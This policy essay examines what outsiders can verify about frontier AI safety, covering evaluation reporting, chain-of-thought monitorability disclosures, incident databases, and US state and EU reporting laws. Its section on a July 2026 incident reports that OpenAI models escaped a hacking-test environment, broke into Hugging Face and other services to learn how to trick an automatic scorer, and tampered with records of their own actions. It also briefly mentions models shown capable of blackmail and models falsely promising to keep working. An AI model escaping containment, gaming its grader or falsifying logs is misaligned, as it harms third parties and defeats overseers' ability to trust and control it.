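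A conclusion about risk also needs a rule that connects it to the test score. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from four developers to see whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to a decision. Anthropic's Claude 4 card did well by this measure. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI's GPT-4o card had a simple scorecard that rated overall risk as "medium". Samadi worries that readers will remember the label and forget the tests behind it.

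### STREAM and three real cards

Samadi's assessment is one reader's interpretation, without a scoring scheme. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one for chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat that the test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with human experts, and the interpretation. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for honestly describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not allow outsiders to repeat a test that uses private models, software or questions.

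Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all worked on STREAM. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), they applied it to three reports from spring 2025. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, all three then settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. In the report for OpenAI's o3, one test of laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, and another met 8 of 22. The best-documented test for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best-documented one for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

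For a test on troubleshooting virology experiments, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

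The virology test also shows how a small change in format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so readers of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

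OpenAI has since adopted the harder version. For one biology test in the GPT-5.6 card, it reports that 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, sets a threshold of 31% based on the stronger experts, and gives Sol's score as 55.5%. It does the same for most of its other biology tests, so readers can see which results would have led to the opposite conclusion. The 2025 scores are therefore out of date, at least for OpenAI.

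### Disclosures about chain of thought

STREAM doesn't cover tests of whether people can still supervise a model. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use automatic monitors to search it for signs of misconduct. This works only as long as the text is readable and reflects what the model is doing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) audits what three leading developers disclose about this, based on their system cards and research up to mid-October.

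| Indicator | Question | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the reasoning and the model's design | Does the model still need to reason in text? | Partial for all three |
| Naturalness | Can a person follow the text? | Partial for all three |
| Faithfulness | Does the text match the model's actual reasoning? | Partial for all three |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor? | Partial for all three |
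| Uplift | How much better is a monitor that reads the reasoning than one that sees only actions? | Full for all three |

A "partial" mark can mean that the developer tested only one area, published the result in a research paper rather than a card, or gave summaries instead of the raw text. Davies and Bearman conclude that disclosing all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported on each, but their marks fully support this only for uplift.

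Even the full disclosures are hard to compare, because companies measure uplift with different tasks, conditions and metrics. Some of the results also rest on very little data. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's monitoring score fell sharply on a test of whether a model falsely promises to keep working in the background. But Sol made so few of these promises that each point on the chart is based on only two to five of them, and OpenAI calls the apparent decline highly uncertain.

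Developers do publish unfavorable test results. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". But the evidence comes largely from private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning. Developers have grounds for withholding it, since rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. Davies and Bearman therefore ask that only qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, be given access. They also want someone with deeper access to repeat their audit.

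### Withholding dangerous test items

The case for secrecy is strongest for tests about weapons, because the questions themselves are hazardous. A detailed account of how testers got a model to answer could also help an attacker do the same. Publishing a test can spoil it, because the questions may enter the training data of later models.

However, readers learn very little about a test that is kept completely secret. The Claude Opus 4 card includes results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the questions require simple facts or planning, or whether the model had to give technical detail or only a summary. With 33 questions, the margin of error can also be as large as 17 percentage points.

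A developer can release much of the information about a test without publishing the test itself. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Publishing a single question also does little to contaminate future training. The number of questions, the answer format, the grading method and the experts' scores are usually safe to publish too. If some details must stay private, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body and print its statement in the report. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep their own secret test sets, which would let someone other than the developer run the test.

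Developers could also number the questions and publish only whether each model got each one right. A 33-row table of these results would not reveal hazardous information. Outsiders could use it to recalculate the total and see whether a new model's higher score reflects steady improvement or a few answers that happened to change.

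## Can published incident reports be counted and compared?

Tests before release can miss faults that appear only once people use a system, so outsiders also want to know how often AI systems cause harm and whether the problem is growing. Counting published incident reports may not be a reliable way to measure this, because the reports come from journalists, companies and members of the public, who don't always agree on what an incident is and have different reasons for reporting one.

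### What a count needs

A count needs a definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several prominent cases, including a $25.6 million scam, the accidental deletion of a company's code, and a demonstration that models are capable of blackmail. A count of actual harms would include the scam and the deletion but not the demonstration, though someone looking for early warnings might consider the demonstration the most important of the three.

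Anyone counting incident reports has to choose a unit, such as the event, the report or the victim, and remove duplicates. They also need the name and version of the system involved, and a severity scale so that a rude reply doesn't count as much as a death. To compare years or companies, they need a denominator, such as the number of users.

These choices can reverse a trend. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice causes four harmful events in 2025 and six in 2026, while its users grow from 20 million to 40 million. Each event harms one person and appears in one newspaper, except one in 2026 that harms 40 people and appears in three.

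| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reports | 4 | 8 | Up 100% |
| Events | 4 | 6 | Up 50% |
| People harmed | 4 | 45 | Up more than tenfold |
| Events per 10 million users | 2 | 1.5 | Down 25% |

A campaigner could truthfully say that reports had doubled, and the company could reply, just as truthfully, that events per user had fallen by a quarter. But that fall could easily be due to chance. If the risk per user had stayed the same, the most likely split of the ten events would have been three in 2025 and seven in 2026, one event away from the actual split of four and six.

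### What the public collections contain

The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, and the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes both, along with an OECD portal for product recalls.

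| Collection | Source of entries | What it covers | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions that people review | Harms and near harms from deployed AI systems | 70 in one classification scheme, 18 in another |
| AI Incidents Monitor | News outlets, in real time | Incidents and hazards | 27 |
| Global Portal on Product Recalls | Government authorities, for 47 jurisdictions | Recalls of any consumer product | 16 |

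The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't is a hazard. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and damaged someone else's computers, that would clearly be an OECD incident, because the definition includes development. It would be harder to classify in a database of harms from deployed systems.

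The collections also measure severity differently. The Monitor's scale mostly concerns physical harm and includes hazard, injury and death. It has no obvious category for the harm to a person who loses a job because of a biased hiring program.

Both AI collections depend heavily on the press. According to Perset and colleagues, the Monitor uses Alexa traffic rank, a measure of website popularity that Amazon discontinued in 2022, to select reputable outlets. This favours events that interest editors at large news sites. A fake video of a celebrity will probably be included, but a wrongly refused benefit may go unreported because the family never learns that software was involved. The totals could also rise just because newspapers hired more AI reporters.

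The AI Incident Database's editors reduce duplicates by grouping articles about the same event, but it isn't always clear where one incident ends and another begins. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 of the database's incidents and found that some patterns of harm are inherently ambiguous. For example, if a scammer uses the same cloned voice on 200 people, an editor could reasonably record one incident or 200.

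Neither collection can therefore show how common AI harms are. They are more useful for finding examples, such as when a hospital wants to know how medical chatbots have failed elsewhere.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD published a framework in 2025 so that countries could collect comparable reports. To build it, Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible fields from the three collections and an older OECD system for classifying AI. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 to fill important gaps.

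Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Most of the information needed to count incidents is optional.

| Needed for a count | Field in the framework | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Five levels from "hazard" to "disaster", or "other" | Yes |
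| Date | First known occurrence | No |
| System's identity | Name and version, as free text | No |
| Number of victims | Deaths, injuries, people affected or financial losses | No |
| Denominator | Breadth of deployment, from a pilot project to widespread use | No |
| Link to other reports of the same event | None | – |

Perset and colleagues made most fields optional to keep reporting simple, and anyone may submit a report. That is sensible for members of the public, since a patient who has received dangerous advice probably doesn't know which version of the model produced it. The developer does know, and the framework already includes a question about whether the person reporting works for the developer. An authority that adopts the framework could require the version only from people who do, since Perset and colleagues expect others to make more fields mandatory where it suits them.

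The severity scale also needs thresholds that different people would apply the same way. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when a country should escalate an incident to international coordination, and proposed some. Until authorities agree on such criteria, one country may classify an incident as "serious" while another classifies the same incident as a "disaster".

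### What developers must report, and what the public will see

Governments can require companies to report events that journalists would never hear about. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the rules in three US states with the EU's Code of Practice. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the Code as one way to comply with the AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
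|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
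| What the public will see | Anonymised annual report, from 2027 | Anonymised annual report, from 2028 | Anonymised annual report, from 2029 | METR lists no duty to publish incident reports |

New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule as California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The trigger in the states is very high. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

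- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

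A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one person to commit suicide would probably not qualify. The EU's reporting threshold is lower. METR lists the deadlines as ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

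California's reporting form has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has the same list, as does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. None of the lists includes the model's name, its version or the number of people harmed. A developer could put these in the description, but if it doesn't, even the state may struggle to count incidents by model. The EU requires more detail, including the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. Developers must also send the EU updates at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

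Outsiders will see very little of the incident reports. California, New York and Illinois all exempt them from their public-records laws, although the Illinois exemption comes from the engrossed text. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The annual report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website. CalMatters (2025) noted that readers won't learn which models were involved.

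The annual totals may also be hard to combine because developers might report the same event to all three states. If each state includes the event in an anonymised total, someone who adds the totals will count it three times and won't have the details needed to notice. A shared incident number, like the hazard identifiers proposed for system cards, would solve this without naming anyone.

The EU is setting up a separate incident-reporting channel for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a standard form for reports to national authorities, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. But Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the EU has postponed the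 obligations for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, which will probably delay most of the incident reports too.

### OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure

The largest recent incident became public without any of these channels. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned what had happened in stages, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts:

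- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI accepted responsibility in a blog post.
- **29 July:** Hugging Face published a technical account with code and evidence from its systems.
- **5 August:** OpenAI staff gave more details at Black Hat, a security conference.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a 37-page report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked them to carry out.

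OpenAI (2026) titled its blog post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone scanning headlines for AI incidents could easily miss that OpenAI's models had caused this one. The text was clearer, identifying the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release model". OpenAI added dated updates to the top of the post on 28 and 29 July, disclosing, among other things, that its models had also used accounts on four other services. Three days after the original post, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account.

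The August reports clarify one statement in OpenAI's first post and correct another. The post said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but this does not mean that the team caught the attack in progress. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The post also said that the models had broken in to obtain the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the models already had a way to produce answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. A database entry made in July would therefore have recorded the wrong motive.

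| Fact | Could outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent broke into Hugging Face | Yes, from Hugging Face's own evidence |
| What the models did from 7 to 13 July, and why | METR and Redwood could, from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied |
| What happened between May, when the activity began, and 7 July | No, apart from OpenAI's account |
| When OpenAI realised that its models were responsible | No, apart from OpenAI's account |
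| What instructions OpenAI gave the models | No, because OpenAI did not publish them |

This is good evidence by the standards of AI incidents, largely because the victim published its own findings. If the escape had affected only OpenAI's computers, outsiders would have had nothing to check OpenAI's account against.

This could also be counted as one incident, if the unit is the escape, or as five, if each affected service counts separately. OpenAI also found a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. A chart of incidents by month would show a jump, which could mean that models had suddenly become better at escaping. It seems at least as likely that OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to search their logs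 or publish what they already knew.

According to Constantin, who cites Politico, the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's disclosure rules. It caused no reported deaths or injuries, and no damage close to $1 billion. The fourth trigger, which covers deceptive models, is harder to rule out, because METR and Redwood found that the models had tampered with records of their own actions. But the models were taking a hacking test at the time, and lawyers could argue over whether that test was "designed to elicit this behavior". In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, so that it would cover conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

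### What 13 organisations publish about harm

OpenAI's August report is unusually detailed. In a 2026 study of 13 organisations, Partnership on AI rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" among the leading organisations and "limited" among the rest. It concluded that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

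Gaps in reporting vary by type of harm. Developers report child sexual abuse material that people generate or upload, but Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Some companies voluntarily disclose security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society. This may be partly because security teams have established ways to report breaches, while no equivalent exists for harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

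Companies could supply the missing denominator. Partnership on AI found that companies that host their own models can track how people use them without compromising privacy. Tracking is much harder for models that people download and run themselves, because the developer doesn't see the conversations. The study's web summary is inconsistent about how widely companies share this information. One table rates progress outside the leading group as "limited" and another as "moderate".

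Companies also exchange some information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Institute found the details of how members use the agreement unclear.

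### What crash data for automated vehicles shows

US regulators have published individual incident reports for one kind of AI system, driving automation. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA put the reports online as spreadsheets that anyone can download, with columns for the manufacturer, model, date, place, speed and injuries. Companies may update a report, and two companies may report the same crash, but an outsider can remove the duplicates in a few minutes because the files include version numbers and a code that links reports of the same event.

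Readers still can't tell from the data whose cars are safest. NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, and 273 of them were Teslas. Honda was next with 90. But the files don't include how many miles people drove with the systems on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some manufacturers relied more on complaints from customers. A company that monitors its cars closely will therefore report more crashes than an equally safe rival that monitors less closely. NHTSA warned readers about both problems.

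Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash and the software version as confidential business information, and Tesla has done so extensively. In those cases, outsiders can see that a car crashed but often can't tell why, or whether a later update fixed the fault.

Even so, a researcher can examine these files, criticise them and combine them with mileage from other sources. Nobody outside government will be able to do that with an anonymised state total. AI developers can more easily supply a denominator than carmakers can, because each request to a hosted model passes through the developers' computers.

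### Reasons for keeping reports confidential

One argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. A company that expects every report to lead to headlines and lawsuits may interpret "critical safety incident" as narrowly as it can, or describe the event in two vague sentences. Aviation offers some support for this argument, as NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, who might otherwise keep quiet about their own mistakes.

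But NASA removes the names from those reports and publishes many of them in a searchable database, which protects the person who made the report without hiding the event. This would be harder for frontier AI, because so few companies develop the models that a date and a short description might identify the developer. The candour argument is also weaker for mandatory reports from companies than for voluntary ones from individuals. A company that fails to report a qualifying incident breaks the law, but the law can't make it write a helpful description. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, concludes that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

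The other main argument is security, since a report may describe an unfixed flaw and publishing it would help attackers. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, so OpenAI had good reason to tell that company before giving the public any details. Such a risk justifies a delay, but usually not permanent secrecy. Hugging Face published its technical account less than two weeks after announcing the break-in.

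A state could publish a few facts about each incident immediately, such as the month, the type of harm and the severity, and add the developer, the model version and the cause once the flaw is fixed. New York may have the power to require something similar, because New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026) allows the office that receives the reports to consider further publication requirements, including requirements to publish information after a critical safety incident.

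## Which legal duties and written commitments can outsiders verify?

California, New York and Illinois will keep incident reports largely confidential, but all three require developers to publish documents about their models and their risk management. Legislators listed the topics these documents must cover and left the format almost entirely to the developers. Only Illinois requires an independent party to check whether developers do what they have written.

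### What each law makes public

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53 did. They use SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and all three states place most duties on large developers. The EU's computing threshold is one-tenth of the states', at 10²⁵ operations.

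| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Same as California, plus a list of large developers that have registered | Same as New York, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
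| Sent only to an authority | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from internal use of models | Same | Same | Incident reports, and the full framework and model report |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Redactions permitted in the model report summary |
| Changes to the framework | New version and reasons published within 30 days | Same | Same | Updated as appropriate |
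| Records kept | Redacted information, for five years | Same | Same, and full audit reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | Incident records, for at least five years |
| Structured format | None | None | "Machine-readable" summaries of risk assessments | None for the public summaries |

The state laws share most of their wording. In the text of SB 53 on AGORA, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as setting risk thresholds and protecting model weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. METR therefore considers New York's law more demanding, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two laws' framework requirements identical. The words "in detail" may not change much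 in practice, since neither state defines how much detail is enough.

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, whether it covers the ten topics, and whether a transparency report appeared by the day of a model's release. It is much harder to tell whether the company followed the framework, because most of the evidence is in its own records. Outsiders can't check the summaries of risks from internal use at all. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made those assessments public. Legislators removed that requirement while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), a hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

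Outsiders may not know which companies the laws cover. Some developers keep their revenue private, and few disclose how much computing power they used in training. The lists of covered companies that New York and Illinois plan to publish will help. California has no such list, but its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies meet them.

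A developer that redacts part of a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. But the transparency report only has to contain summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and a sentence such as "The model did not reach our threshold for biological risk" might be enough. Leaving the sample size out of a summary isn't a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to mention the omission.

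### Old versions and file formats

When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. None of the three states requires it to keep the old version online or mark what changed. A reader needs a saved copy of the previous text to check whether the justification covers every change. The five-year retention rule doesn't help, because it applies only to redacted information, which the developer keeps private.

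The states have no rule for corrections to transparency reports. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but it decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own framework. A company that regards an update as minor can therefore skip the report. Google's Deep Think update led to a similar argument over whether the company's existing evaluations still applied.

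Illinois is the only one of the three states to address file formats. The Senate-passed version of SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires large developers to provide their summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims." Morrison Foerster lists the same duty in the signed law. The requirement covers the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps the developer took under its framework. It doesn't cover the facts that are easiest to put in a database, such as the release date and supported languages.

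The Senate's version doesn't define "machine-readable" or name a schema. It also allows developers to put the summaries in a system card, without specifying whether a PDF would qualify. A developer could put four paragraphs of prose into a JSON file and argue that it had complied. Software could open the file, but outsiders would still have to interpret the prose to compare two companies' results. If the large developers agreed on fields for the model snapshot, test, score and sample size, outsiders could do much less copying, even with the provision as written.

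New York may be able to add a format requirement through rulemaking, without passing another law. The same rulemaking power could make more incident information public.

### What the EU makes public

The EU collects more information than the US states but shares less of it with the public. Under the Code of Practice, a developer sends the European AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model, covering the model's design and capabilities, its risks, and why the developer considers those risks acceptable. The developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. An outsider who finds no summary can't easily tell whether the developer was entitled to withhold it, because the answer depends on the confidential report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show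 by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

The Code's transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and developers must keep earlier versions of this documentation for ten years. This is close to what outsiders need, but the form is meant for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, and developers don't have to publish it.

Two other EU duties are more public. The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, and the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. The template has fixed headings and asks for the main datasets, broad size ranges, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The fixed headings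 let readers compare summaries, but readers can't check them against the training data, which stays private.

Under the other duty, providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, will have to register them in an EU database. Article 71 of the AI Act requires the public part of the database to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. This is a stronger commitment to structured data than any of the three states has made, although entries for law enforcement and migration go into a restricted section. Because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, the database may have few entries before December 2027. It lists particular applications, so it won't help someone compare frontier models.

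### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. DLA Piper (2026) describes SB 315 as the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. California's bill also required such audits, starting in 2030, until legislators removed the requirement.

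The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that covers:

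- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

METR calls this a procedural audit because under the law it covers whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to running a biology test before each release and adding extra safeguards if the score exceeds 80%. The auditor would check that staff ran the test, recorded the score and added the safeguards if necessary. They could also compare the published summary with the internal results. They wouldn't have to decide whether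 80% was a sensible threshold or whether the test could detect a dangerous model.

Even so, an audit of this kind could establish things that outsiders can't, such as whether a company carried out an assessment it promised but never published. The audit's value depends on how specific the promises in the company's framework are. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, points out that an auditor checking a company against vague promises will probably find that it kept them.

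The payment rules also leave an auditor who wants next year's contract with some reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Illinois doesn't license auditors, but a federal discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", which DLA Piper describes as bipartisan, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

### xAI and the 50% threshold

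Without audits, outsiders have to compare a company's promises with whatever else it publishes. The Midas Project has done this for several developers.

In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework. By Gallagher's account, it committed xAI not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. A week later, the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replied that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, since it acts with less supervision than a chatbot.

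This case is unusually easy to check because the limit and the score refer to the same test and both were public. The remaining disagreement is about whether the limit had an exception. As Gallagher describes the limit, it had none for coding models, so the more natural reading is that the developer broke its promise. It did not breach SB 53, which was not yet in effect.

xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" that falls just below the threshold, but the comparison makes sense only if 49% is the share of lies. A field stating whether a lower score is better would prevent this kind of confusion. The result is also too close to the limit to mean much on its own. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 50%. xAI's limit, as Gallagher reports it, applies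 to the measured score, and by that standard the model passed.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The second case is a possible breach of SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each.

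The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and found none. Anyone can repeat this check with a text search. In September, the group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices match specific legal requirements. The cards contain substantial safety results. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, a gap that stood out because the Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier.

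It is documented that the tiers are missing, but OpenAI has only been accused of a violation. It may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute is over whether its transparency reports included the required results. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its own framework, which is a separate violation. Outsiders can't tell which happened. An auditor with access to the company's records could find out quickly, but Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028.

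### The wording that decided GPT-5.3-Codex

The third case depends on how one interprets a sentence. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. According to Gallagher, the Preparedness Framework required a model at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI announced that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

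OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, each concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Outsiders found the problem because OpenAI published both the rule and its admission. They couldn't settle it because no independent body had the authority to interpret the framework before the model's release. OpenAI's reading would also make the rule very hard to test. If the safeguards depend on a capability that the company can't measure reliably, neither it nor anyone else can show that a model requires them. Whether OpenAI broke its framework therefore remains in dispute. A clearer rule could have prevented the dispute, and xAI's numerical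 limit left less room for one.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has put its detailed promises and its legal commitments in separate documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy began as "if-then" commitments: if a model reached a given capability, the company would add specified safeguards or pause. Anthropic supported SB 53, and shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than rely on its existing policy to comply. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them.

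| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary commitments | Compliance with SB 53 |
| Content, by Gallagher's account | Detailed | Vague and discretionary |
| Can California penalise a failure to follow it? | Not as the company's legal framework | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |

In February 2026, Anthropic also weakened the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

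Gallagher concludes that Anthropic treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments", and expects less careful companies to do the same. Her strongest evidence is that Anthropic wrote a weaker policy when it could have submitted the detailed one it already had.

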